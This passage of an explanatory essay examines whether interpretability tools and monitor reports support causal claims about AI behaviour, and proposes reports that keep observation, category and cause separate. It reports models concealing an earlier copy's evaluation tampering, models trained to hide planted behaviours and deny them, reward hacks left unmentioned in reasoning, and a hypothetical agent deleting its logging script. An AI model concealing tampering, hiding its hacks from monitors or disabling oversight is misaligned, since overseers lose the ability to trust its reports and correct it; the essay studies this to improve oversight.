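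In a test of honesty, models read a note in which an earlier copy of themselves admitted making an evaluation too easy, to keep AI out of autonomous weapons. The researchers then asked the models whether they had noticed anything suspicious. DeepSeek R1 concealed the tampering in 46.9% of runs, but in only 7.4% when the note came from a human whistleblower. It showed the same preference when the note gave other reasons for the tampering, such as surveillance, so the researchers concluded that R1's motive was consistency with its earlier self. However, R1 concealed the tampering much less often when the note ended by telling it to make its own decision. For DeepSeek v3.2, the effect of who had tampered depended on why they had done it, and the researchers said they would have little confidence in predicting its behaviour for an untested combination of the two.

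## What interpretability tools show about causes

Investigators of AI agents mostly establish causes by editing what a model reads and running it again. Interpretability tools instead describe the model's internal state during the original run. These descriptions usually put the state in a category, such as suspecting a test. In 2026, researchers tested whether such descriptions also help identify causes and found no benefit.

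### What four tools output

A linear probe scores an activation for one property that researchers chose in advance, such as whether a statement is true. A high score supports the category claim that the activation resembles those from examples labelled "true". The model may carry this information without using it.

A sparse autoencoder outputs a list of active features, with a strength for each. Training rewards it for rebuilding the activation from only a few features, whether or not people can make sense of them. A person or a language model then names each feature by reading the texts that activate it most, and that name is a category claim. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that the usual check on a name is how well it predicts where the feature will be active in other text. A name can pass this check by describing something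 that only tends to accompany what the feature does.

An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations and a question, and answers in ordinary language. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained theirs on about a million examples, including yes-or-no questions about a text and exercises in predicting the words around an activation. The oracle's answer is again a category claim, and often a doubtful one. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that answers were often too vague to disprove. Many apparent successes came from "text inversion", in which the oracle reconstructs the nearby text from the activation and bases its answer on that text.

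A natural-language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, outputs a few short paragraphs about a single activation. It consists of two adapted copies of the model under study. One turns the activation into text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

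FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h is the activation, ĥ is its reconstruction, h̄ is the average activation, and E is an average over many cases. Always guessing h̄ would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Šekrst and Geld argue that this score measures whether a text identifies an activation, not whether it explains what the activation does. Suppose an NLA describes a state as active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first part is enough to rebuild the activation, the second can be false without lowering the score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from NLA texts and found that removing a true claim damaged the rebuilt activation more than removing a false one, though the trend was noisy. They tested claims about the text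 the model had read, which anyone can check, but not claims about the model's thinking.

Any of the four outputs can support an anomaly claim if someone compares it with outputs on normal cases, but none supports a causal claim by itself. An oracle's or NLA's output may include the word "because", but its training doesn't check that causal claim against experimental results.

### Predicting the result of an edit

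Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, made that comparison with a procedure called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). They took 4,714 prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and proceeded as follows:

1. Collect 30 responses to each prompt from the model under study.
2. Have Claude Opus 4.6 pick out unexpected behaviours that occur in at least 30% of the responses.
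3. Have an agent edit the prompt in roughly 10 to 15 ways, collect 30 new responses each time and measure how the rate of the behaviour changes.
4. Have a judge score how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and drop the weaker investigations.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B read a program and misreported the range of numbers a function could return. The function had parameters named "max" and "min", but its arithmetic allowed results above "max". Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses, and in 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b".

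The agent's explanations could still be wrong, so the evaluation used only the measured outcomes. Each test item claimed that a particular edit would change the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues counted the claim as true if the edit moved the rate by at least 50 points and false if it moved the rate by at most 15, and they left out everything in between. The gap is sensible because, with 30 responses on each side and a rate near 50%, chance alone gives the measured difference a standard deviation of about 13 points. They also dropped claims with a vague mechanism, effects that failed to reproduce and edits that changed several things at once, though the result was the same without these filters.

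A predictor, itself a language model, then read the original transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true. Other predictors could also make up to five calls to one interpretability tool. These are the AUROC scores on 1,294 claims about Gemma, where 0.5 is chance:

| Evidence available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
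| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on the transcript for any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions significantly worse. The result was the same for a second model under study, Qwen3-8B. Karvonen and colleagues also varied the number of calls and had Claude Fable 5 try to improve each tool's prompts and settings overnight, but found no gain.

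### The missing link between feature and behaviour

The tools did change some of the predictors' answers. With the NLA, Opus changed its yes-or-no answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, usually to predict that the edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, an overall loss of about two points.

Karvonen and colleagues looked for the reason in the NLA's texts. These almost always mentioned both the prompt feature that an edit targeted and the behaviour it affected, but both were usually visible in the transcript already. A statement that one caused the other appeared for only 3 of 479 true claims (0.6%). Reading the NLA's output at every position in the transcript, instead of only those the predictor had chosen, raised this to 1.2%. Looser hints appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones,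 but adding them to the transcript-only prediction improved its AUROC by just 0.001.

An accurate-sounding description could also suggest the wrong cause. A user asked Gemma what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". That name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing the default removed the behaviour. The NLA's texts mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had picked a celebrity and that the default didn't matter. When given only the transcript, the predictor had leaned towards the default as the cause, which was correct.

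In another case, the NLA helped the predictor identify the cause of an error. Gemma had wrongly explained a fragment of code as a trick to stop a compiler from optimising it. The fragment appeared in the output of a decompiler, a program that reconstructs source code, and the predictor at first attributed the error to that context. The NLA's texts repeated the idea about optimisation and never mentioned decompilers, so the predictor correctly concluded that Gemma had memorised the association between the fragment and the trick.

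Better descriptions may not solve the problem. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) built a natural language autoencoder (NLA) for Qwen3-8B that reads activations from many layers and earlier positions, and finished its training by rewarding accurate claims. In one test, they gave Qwen 31 multiple-choice questions, with a black square beside the correct option in the first 30 and beside a wrong option in the last. When Qwen got the last question wrong, a judge used the NLA's text to decide whether the square was responsible. Bazzani and Mossing determined the true answer by removing the square. If Qwen then chose correctly, the square had influenced it, and if it gave the same wrong answer, the square had not.

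The improved NLA did better on most of their tests and made more accurate claims about the text, but it did no better on this test. An earlier test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used similar squares but checked only whether they marked correct answers. That is a fact about the text, and it doesn't show what the model would have done without the squares.

Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about counterfactual behaviour. This is plausible because an activation records what a model computed from one input, while a causal claim also concerns inputs the model never received. The model's response to those inputs would depend on its weights. Karvonen and colleagues leave open the possibility that the causal link is present in the activations but current tools fail to express it.

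### Simple mistakes and claims about belief

CHIVE's behaviours were mostly simple, such as coding errors and odd choices in short stories. Karvonen and colleagues note in a summary on Anthropic's alignment blog that developers use these tools on more sophisticated behaviour, such as a model writing code to fool a grader. Such behaviour may have clearer internal representations. But if a tool can't help with simple causes that anyone can check, there is little reason to be confident in it for harder ones.

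Developers also tend to make claims about a model's beliefs, such as that it "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". CHIVE didn't test claims of this kind, and detecting a belief can be useful in itself. However, Karvonen and colleagues observe that this belief is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the permissions without it, which is a causal claim. Researchers also often read activations after the model has acted, and a representation of having deceived someone isn't the same as an earlier intention to deceive. Karvonen and colleagues advise treating tool outputs as suggestive evidence for causal claims and, where possible, checking those claims by changing the prompt or the activations.

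A common defence of these tools is that they generate hypotheses for other methods to test. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the NLA's texts repeatedly mentioned the idea that the user was really a Russian speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training data, and found examples in which the prompt had been translated but the answer had not. This supports their explanation, although a counterfactual test would require retraining the model without those examples.

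Karvonen and colleagues doubt that the tool was needed. They described this behaviour and three others from the NLA study to two older Claude models, leaving out the causes, and asked for five hypotheses each time. For every behaviour, the published cause was among a model's first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers, which may have made guessing easier. Even so, the test suggests that once somebody has noticed a behaviour, thinking of the right cause is often easier than telling it from the wrong ones.

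### Changing a feature and measuring the effect

CHIVE's predictors could read activations but not alter them, because altering them would have come close to running the experiment they were supposed to predict. Methods that do intervene provide a different kind of evidence. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes one used at OpenAI to find which features (latents) lead a model to misbehave.

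OpenAI's earlier method compared a model before and after harmful training, and picked out the features whose activity had changed most. A large change is an anomaly, and the most anomalous feature need not be the one responsible. The newer method estimates each feature's effect on a response. The full calculation would replace the feature's activity with its average value and measure how much less probable the response became, but their sparse autoencoders typically have about two million features, and each would need its own run. Attribution uses an approximation instead:

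δ = −(g · d)((a − ā) · d)

Here a is the activation at one point in the prompt, ā is the average activation and d is the feature's direction. The loss is higher when the response is less probable, and g is the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with the activation. Suppose g · d is −0.2 and the feature is 3 units more active than average. Then δ is 0.6, so returning the feature to its average should raise the loss by about 0.6. If the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the response's probability, the response would become about 45% less probable. The estimate is poor when the gradient changes a lot between the feature's current value and its average.

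Dupre la Tour and Mossing studied a model that had learned to give false health information and, as a side effect, behaved badly on unrelated subjects. They collected 35 pairs of good and bad responses, each pair answering the same prompt, and chose the 100 features whose attribution differed most. They did the same with 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have.

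Then they tested the estimates by steering. They suppressed each feature in the misbehaving model and, separately, strengthened it in a well-behaved one. The features chosen by attribution had a larger average effect than those chosen by the older method, and more of them changed behaviour. One feature ranked first in both studies, and strengthening it increased misaligned responses by 53% and undue endorsement by 40%.

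Steering a well-behaved model by strengthening a feature shows that the feature can produce bad responses, though perhaps at a level it never reaches in ordinary use. Suppressing the feature in the misbehaving model comes closer to testing whether that model's bad responses would have occurred without it.

### Influence without a correct label

That top feature is hard to name. The words most closely associated with its direction included "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable". GPT-5 described the passages that activated it most as long political arguments. Steering with it produced aggressive and sometimes violent rhetoric. Dupre la Tour and Mossing called it the "provocative" feature, but "political" or "extreme" would also have been defensible. The choice of name doesn't affect the steering results, because steering acts on a direction in the activations.

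To test the label, researchers would need texts for which the possible labels lead to different predictions. If the feature represents provocation, it should be active on a furious restaurant review and inactive on a calm essay about tax policy, and if it represents politics, the opposite should be true.

Šekrst and Geld raise the same problem about a more striking experiment. Claude Opus 4.6 was asked for an odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even numbers. It almost always gave an even number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the NLA's text to say that even numbers were "penalized" instead of "rewarded", turned both versions back into activations and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than when it was steered with a random vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this as evidence that the NLA had captured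 the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state influenced the choice, but argue that it could equally be a representation of the instructions or a disposition towards a particular output.

The experiment supports the part of the label about reward, but it didn't test whether the state is a belief. The edit changed only the words about reward, and the output shifted in the direction expected from those words, so the state probably has something to do with which numbers earn a reward.

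The label on a feature is better supported when it leads to a specific prediction that turns out to be correct. Šekrst and Geld cite an experiment in which Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. When researchers replaced a feature labelled "Texas" with one for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento, a result that few other labels would have led them to expect.

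### Finding planted behaviours

Interpretability tools have worked better when researchers trained a model to hide something. In *Activation Oracles*, some models had learned to hint at a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compare tools more broadly in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. Some versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from invented documents describing it. All the versions were then trained not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses matched the planted behaviour.

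| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with varied prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Completing a reply someone else began, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best methods need no access to activations. Without the helper model, the same three did no better than ordinary conversation. Steering towards honesty did harm because the steered models often falsely admitted to misbehaviour, so the agent pursued false leads. The steering vector influenced what the models said, but "honesty" was a poor name for its effect.

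When the training against confession was milder, tools that read or alter activations raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents, but made almost no difference on models trained on conversations. When that training was stronger, the tools lowered the agent's success rate by three to four percentage points on both kinds of model.

These results are compatible with CHIVE's, partly because the tasks differ. An AuditBench agent has to identify the category of hidden behaviour a model has, while in CHIVE the behaviour was given and the question was whether a particular edit would change it. AuditBench agents could also follow up on what they read. One model was biased against AI regulation, and ordinary conversation exposed this in only 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, the agent saw features related to regulation, questioned the model about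 AI policy and found evidence of the bias in its answers in 8 of 16 runs.

Planted behaviours also leave unusual traces. Karvonen and colleagues explain that a good way to find a secret word is to look for concepts that are active as the model begins its reply but absent from the prompt. This is anomaly detection, with the prompt as the baseline. But the cause of a natural behaviour is usually an ordinary part of the prompt, like the parameter names that misled Gemma, so it doesn't stand out.

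A "root cause" finding may be a category claim even when researchers planted the cause. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated a model trained to exploit supposed flaws in its grading system. The model had learned about these flaws from documents describing a fictional Oxford study. Agents with an NLA could identify this root cause without seeing the training data, and a sparse autoencoder didn't help. To succeed, an agent had to show that the model knew of the flaws as a documented phenomenon, but not that removing this knowledge would change the model's behaviour. The researchers could mark the answers because they had planted the knowledge.

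Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such narrow training may make their models easier to investigate than models whose bad behaviour has more diffuse origins. In the group that was hardest to investigate, which was trained on conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 points. The researchers don't know which group best resembles a future model that conceals bad behaviour.

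## How merged reports mislead overseers, and what a separated report contains

Overseers often receive labels from monitors and interpretability tools in a merged report, which combines an observation, a category and a cause in one statement, such as "the agent disabled its logging to avoid oversight". Somebody may have confirmed that the agent disabled its logging, matched this to a policy and guessed the motive, but the sentence presents all three with the same certainty. A report that leaves out the cause can also mislead, because people tend to infer a cause from the category's name.

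### Hearing a cause in a name

Even a meaningless name can make an explanation more satisfying. Giffin, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2017), in *The explanatory effect of a label*, had 160 adults in the United States each read one of four stories about odd behaviour. In one, a man called Randy takes an expensive painting from his office after a co-worker jokes that he should. Half the readers learned that Randy has a tendency to imitate others and obey commands, while the other half learned that he has Depathapy, described as that same tendency. The researchers had invented the word and used it in all four stories, so it added no information. Including it still raised the explanation's average rating from 3.40 to 4.40 on a scale from 1 to 7.

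In a second experiment, both versions called the tendency a "condition", to check whether the name had helped only by suggesting that a condition existed. The name still raised the rating, from 3.58 to 4.39. In the third experiment, both versions also stated that the condition causes the tendency, and the name no longer made a significant difference. The paper lists averages of 3.74 without the name and 4.08 with it, but its statistical tests imply that the first should be about 4.3, so 3.74 is probably a misprint. If so, stating a cause improved the unnamed explanation about as much as the name had before.

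Giffin and colleagues conclude that readers infer a cause from a name, so the name adds little once readers have been told a cause. In the first two experiments, readers who saw the name also agreed more strongly that everyone with the tendency shares a common cause, and this belief partly accounted for the higher ratings. They also blamed the person less in the first experiment (4.55 against 5.40), but the second experiment did not confirm this.

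Aslanov, Sudorgina and Kotov (2022), in *The Explanatory Effect of a Label*, repeated the first experiment in Russian with 314 people. The name again made the explanation more satisfying, but it had no effect on belief in a common cause. They then asked 133 students to recall a story a week after reading it. Of the 68 who had seen the name, 72% described the behaviour as an illness, compared with 25% of the others, although only 5 remembered the word "Depathapy". Aslanov and colleagues think that the name leads people to classify the behaviour as a disease and then draw on what they know about diseases.

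The two accounts overlap, since people expect diseases to cause symptoms. The question about a common cause was also an imperfect test, because a reader can believe that Depathapy made Randy take the painting without believing that everybody with Depathapy got it the same way. The Russian study did not repeat the third experiment, which is the most direct evidence for the causal account. On either account, readers believed something that nobody had told them. An overseer who reads "tampering" might likewise infer a motive and remember it long after forgetting the evidence.

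Overseers may be harder to mislead than laypeople, though, because they are specialists. *What Gives a Diagnostic Label Value?* (Hemmatian, Chan and Sloman, 2020) describes a psychiatrist who asks why a patient has certain symptoms and is told "because he has perreptophobia". Psychiatrists already used that name in one version, while two colleagues had just coined it in the other. Mental health professionals thought poorly of such circular answers but still preferred the names in common use (p = 0.039). This preference disappeared when the experiment drew their attention to the difference between the versions, but it persisted among laypeople. Laypeople also continued to infer a common cause after reading that there was none.

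The evidence on professionals is weak. The result is close to the usual threshold for significance, and the poster reports 201 professionals although its total allows for only 132. The experiment also compared familiar names with new ones, rather than comparing having a name with having none. It still suggests that experts can resist the effect once they see it, which is a modest argument for a report that shows a completed category field next to an empty cause field.

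The effect also occurs in politics. *Label Entrenchment Heuristic in Political Communities* (Molnar and Sloman, 2025) reports four experiments in which American partisans found circular explanations more informative when the label was established in a political community, whether or not they belonged to that community. "Scheming" and "sandbagging" are established labels among AI safety researchers, so circular explanations that use them could also seem more informative, but none of these experiments used reports about AI systems.

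### Professionals who follow a wrong label

A wrong label can also override what a professional sees. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for breast images. A supposed AI product suggested a category for each image. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

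| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced group still lost 37 percentage points. The review cautions against applying these figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated. Still, an overseer who gets a category from a monitor is in much the same position as these radiologists, but usually has no image to look at.

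An obvious remedy is to supply reasons or alternatives along with the label. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested both on 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 patients. Some had no AI support. The rest had GPT-4's diagnosis alone, its diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, or its five most likely diagnoses in order, each with a short justification. When GPT-4's first choice was wrong, the radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis at these rates:

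| What GPT-4 supplied | Same wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 25% to 31% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 30% |
| Five diagnoses in order | 63% to 80% |

(The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct.)

This complicates the case for listing alternatives in reports. The comparison is rough because the cases differed between formats. GPT-4's first choice was wrong on seven cases with the list, five with the single diagnosis and four with the reasoning, and the radiologists might have made some of the same mistakes unaided. Still, the result suggests that a ranked list can strengthen belief in whatever comes first. A list of alternatives is probably safer if it includes, for each one, an observation that would count against it.

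Overall, radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, while the other two formats brought no significant gain. Some of this gain may be because GPT-4 was right more often when it wrote out its reasoning. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases on which GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, the advantage disappeared, although another analysis that adjusted for correctness still found one. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that physicians who received a biased answer from an AI often did no better on their second attempt, or did worse, and that seeing the model's reasoning did not help. The study's estimates are too imprecise to give the size of the effect.

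Security operations centres, where analysts sort through alerts about possible intrusions, are the closest parallel to AI oversight. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that investigates alerts and drafts reports, and studied its use at a university. In more than 90% of cases, analysts reused its output in the report that closed the ticket. They did not necessarily trust it too much, since the agent presented its evidence in the same form as a manual investigation, with screenshots of what it had looked up. The researchers found that being easy to check mattered more for adoption than accuracy alone. But when analysts reuse a draft, its wording can become the organisation's permanent record, and if the draft merges a category with a cause, the record will too.

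According to *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), there is little research on how the wording of alerts affects analysts' decisions, particularly where one kind of error is much worse than the other. In AI oversight, the two kinds of error are often unequal in this way.

### The price of the wrong response

Since a mistake and a deliberate evasion call for different safeguards, confusing them has a price. In the case of the deleted script, suppose the company has two possible responses:

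- A rule that a person must confirm each deletion costs 1 and stops mistakes, but not an agent that intends to escape monitoring.
- Strong restrictions cost 15 and stop both.

If the agent does intend to escape and the company fails to stop it, the loss is 200. The units are arbitrary, and only the ratios matter. With p as the probability of intent, the expected costs are:

Confirmation rule: 1 + 200p

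Strong restrictions: 15

The two are equal when p is 7%. Below that, the confirmation rule is cheaper, and above it, the restrictions are. A third option is to spend 3 on an investigation that reveals the cause and then choose the matching response:

Investigation first: 3 + 1 × (1 − p) + 15p = 4 + 14p

| Probability of intent | Confirmation rule | Strong restrictions | Investigation first |
|---|---|---|---|
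| 2% | 5 | 15 | 4.3 |
| 7% | 15 | 15 | 5.0 |
| 10% | 21 | 15 | 5.4 |
| 50% | 101 | 15 | 11.0 |
| 90% | 181 | 15 | 16.6 |

At 10%, the investigation lowers the expected loss from 15 to 5.4. It has the lowest expected loss of any option between about 1.6% and 79%, so the overseer doesn't need a precise estimate to justify it.

A merged report can hide this option by making the cause seem settled. If the evidence supports a 2% chance of intent but the overseer reads "disabled its logging to avoid oversight" and imposes the restrictions, the cost to the company is 15 when it could have been about 4 or 5. A reassuring report can do more damage. If the chance of intent is really 10% and the report reads "removed a slow script", the overseer will probably choose the confirmation rule, at an expected cost of 21. This mistake is easy to make because benign explanations of alarming behaviour often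 turn out to be right.

Real investigations don't always reveal the cause. If this one detected 80% of intentional cases and never mistook an accident for intent, the expected loss at 10% would be 9.1, still well below 15. It would have to detect about 48% of them to be worth doing.

### Fewer flags, more of the behaviour

Overseers can make the opposite error when flags become rarer. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a reward hacking penalty to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. Someone who watched only the reasoning would have had good reason to think the problem was going away.

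Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives further details in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and not part of any released model. Solution features associated with hacking increased by 26% during training. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

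If those features track the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. The model mentioned about 89 of the 100 and 80 of the 126, so the number it left out rose from 11 to 46. A monitor that caught every mention would have raised 10% fewer flags while hacking rose by a quarter. A monitor that counted hacking-related words would have been further off.

The report also describes a comparable run in which Google hid the reasoning during training, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty, rather than training in general, made the model stop mentioning its hacks. Dragan and Popa give the case as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

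When a monitor raises fewer flags, the model may be showing the behaviour less often, or the monitor may be missing more of it. A report of falling numbers should therefore include the result of a check on whether the monitor still catches as large a share of the behaviour as before. One way to check is to test the monitor on cases where the solutions themselves show whether the behaviour occurred.

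### How two older fields keep the claims apart

Air accident investigators have faced this problem for decades. Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, which sets the international rules for their work, provides a standard report format with separate parts for factual information, analysis, conclusions and safety recommendations. The factual part covers subjects such as the weather, the wreckage and the flight recorders, while causes appear later, in the conclusions. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) states a "probable cause", but sometimes reports that it could not find one.

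It did so after United Airlines Flight 585, a Boeing 737, crashed near Colorado Springs in 1991 and killed all 25 people on board. In its 1992 report, the NTSB could not explain the crash conclusively, but it named a fault in the aircraft's controls and an unusually severe atmospheric disturbance as the two likely possibilities. Another 737 crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994, and the crew of a third briefly lost control in 1996 but landed safely. Investigators eventually traced all three events to a valve that could jam and move the rudder in the opposite direction to the one the pilots intended. In 2001, the NTSB amended its report on the Colorado Springs crash to give this as the probable cause. If the NTSB had settled on the weather in 1992, investigators might have been slower to connect the three events.

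Drug safety has separate terms for what happened and what caused it. An adverse event is any unwanted medical occurrence in a patient who has received a drug, whether or not the drug caused it. An adverse reaction requires at least a reasonable possibility that the drug caused it. A patient who breaks a leg in a car crash during a trial has had an adverse event. The event becomes a suspected reaction if the drug may have made the patient drowsy at the wheel.

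The distinction lets doctors record events without first deciding what caused them, and researchers can then compare groups. Suppose 120 of 1,000 patients on a drug report headaches, and 100 of 1,000 on a placebo. All 220 headaches are adverse events. The drug probably caused about 20 of them, but the comparison can't identify which 20. For a single patient, a doctor can stop the drug to see whether the headaches go away, and sometimes restart it to see whether they return. This is an imperfect counterfactual test, because headaches also come and go on their own.

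Drug regulators also look for anomalies. If liver damage appears in 3% of the reports about one drug and 1% of the reports about all other drugs, the ratio of 3 is a reason to investigate. The ratio doesn't show that the drug damages livers, because doctors may have reported more cases after reading about the risk in the news.

The causality scale of the World Health Organization's monitoring centre in Uppsala runs from "certain" to "unlikely", with two more categories for cases that can't be rated. A case is "conditional" when more data are needed or on their way, and "unassessable" when the information is insufficient or contradictory and nobody can improve it. An AI overseer could use the same distinction to tell whether an answer is worth waiting for.

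### A form for the deleted script

A separated report on an AI system can use the same principles. It has one entry each for the observation, the anomaly, the category and the cause, and each entry has its own evidence, confidence and live alternatives, meaning the other possibilities that the evidence has not ruled out. "Unknown" is an acceptable answer in any entry. For the deleted script, the form might look like this, with invented percentages:

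| Entry | Claim | Evidence | Confidence | Live alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | The agent deleted the logging script at 2:05 | The monitor saw the command, and the file is gone | 99% | Another program deleted it first |
| Anomaly | Unusual for this agent | 3 such deletions in 2,000 recorded runs | 95% | Ordinary, if this counts as a clean-up run (40% of those include a deletion) |
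| Category | Tampering: an unauthorised change that reduces what the people in charge can see | No instruction allowed it, and no other saved log covers every command | 85% | A programmer allowed it in conversation, or the script had already stopped working |
| Cause | Unknown | The agent had to speed up the tests, and wrote that the script adds two seconds to each command | No cause reaches 80% | To cut delay (55%), mistaken for leftover code (25%), to escape monitoring (10%), something else (10%) |

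The reporter enters a claim only if its probability is at least 80%, as in the earlier example of classifiers that may abstain, and otherwise writes "unknown". The delay explanation is the best available but falls well short of 80%, so the entry is "unknown". The overseer can still choose a response, because the cost calculation uses the 10% probability of escaping monitoring, and it favors investigating. Even if half of "something else" turned out to be just as dangerous, raising that probability to 15%, investigating would cost 6.1, compared with 15 for the restrictions.

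The overseer also needs to know what would change the answer. For the category, somebody can ask the programmers and look up when the script last worked. For the cause, Anthropic considers what a model appeared to believe, what alternatives it had, what it wrote in its reasoning (which the company treats cautiously) and how changes to the situation affected its behaviour. The form could list three changes to try on saved copies of the run:

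| Change | If the aim was to cut delay | If it took the script for leftover code | If the aim was to escape monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the script instantaneous | Fewer deletions | No change | No change |
| Add a comment that the security team uses the script | Perhaps fewer | Fewer | No change, or more |
| Tell the agent that a second log records the same commands | No change | No change | Fewer |

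The comment test is the hardest of the three to interpret, because the comment might also deter an agent that only wanted to save time. The tests are practical only if the deletion recurs fairly often when the team replays the run. If it happens in half the replays, a few dozen replays per condition will reveal a large effect. If it happens in one replay out of 700, the team may have to enter "unassessable".

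Busy readers will see only the first line, so the summary must also separate the claims. It could read: "The agent deleted its command log. This is probably tampering under our policy. The cause is unknown, with a 10% chance of intent to escape monitoring." This is only slightly longer than the merged version.

Nobody has tested this form on overseers, and the radiology results suggest caution with the last column. An overseer might take "to cut delay (55%)" as the answer because it comes first. Listing the causes alphabetically, or putting the most serious one first, might reduce that risk.

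### Objections to separate entries

Urgent action often can't wait for a cause, and the form doesn't require it to. A company can decide in advance that any probable tampering pauses the agent, whatever the motive. Aviation regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of its second fatal crash in March 2019, long before investigators published their final report. In the cost example, a temporary pause that cost 2 would raise the expected cost of investigating from 5.4 to 7.4, which is still half the cost of permanent restrictions. But people may later mistake the emergency measure for a finding, and remember the agent as the one that was shut down for trying to escape. Recording the pause as a response to the category, with the cause still marked unknown, should make that less likely. Whoever pauses the agent should save the state of the run first, or there may be nothing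 left to investigate.

Another objection is that separating categories from causes is artificial, because many categories, such as "heart attack", carry causal information. A category can be evidence about a cause. If a company had investigated 100 earlier cases of tampering and found intent in 30, the label alone would be a reason to start from a 30% probability of intent rather than 10%. That figure belongs in the cause entry as evidence, where the overseer can ask whether the 100 cases were typical. They may not have been, since companies probably investigate the most suspicious cases first.

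If the company's definition of "tampering" includes the motive, tampering can't be more probable than the motive, so with these numbers its probability would drop from 85% to at most 10%. The reporter should then enter the category as unknown or use the definition that leaves out motive. The form does not allow a reporter to enter 85% based on evidence for the definition without motive and leave the overseer to assume the one that includes it.

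The strongest practical objection to separate fields is that they will produce more hedging and more work. A cautious reporter could write "unknown" everywhere and never be wrong. One safeguard is to require each "unknown" to list what the reporter checked and what would settle the question, so that writing it takes more effort than guessing. But a merged sentence often needs more hedging than separate entries do. In "The agent may have tampered with its logging to escape monitoring", a single "may" covers three claims and has to reflect the least certain of them, so the reader can't tell that the deletion is practically certain. With separate entries, the reporter can state the deletion as fact and reserve the doubt for the motive.

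Separating the entries adds work. The detector described earlier, which raised 10,094 flags a day, would create 841 hours of paperwork a day if each form took a person five minutes. A program can fill in the observation and the anomaly, and people need to complete the rest only for flags that somebody might act on. AI drafting may help with those. Banstola and colleagues estimate that their agent saved its heaviest users 30% to 50% of the time they spent on each ticket, though the comparison relied on the analysts' own estimates of how long manual work took. They also found that analysts wanted different layouts and levels of detail, and used the tool more when they could adjust them. A company could let its overseers rearrange the form, as long as the entries stay separate.

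## Training and testing AI systems to keep the three claims apart

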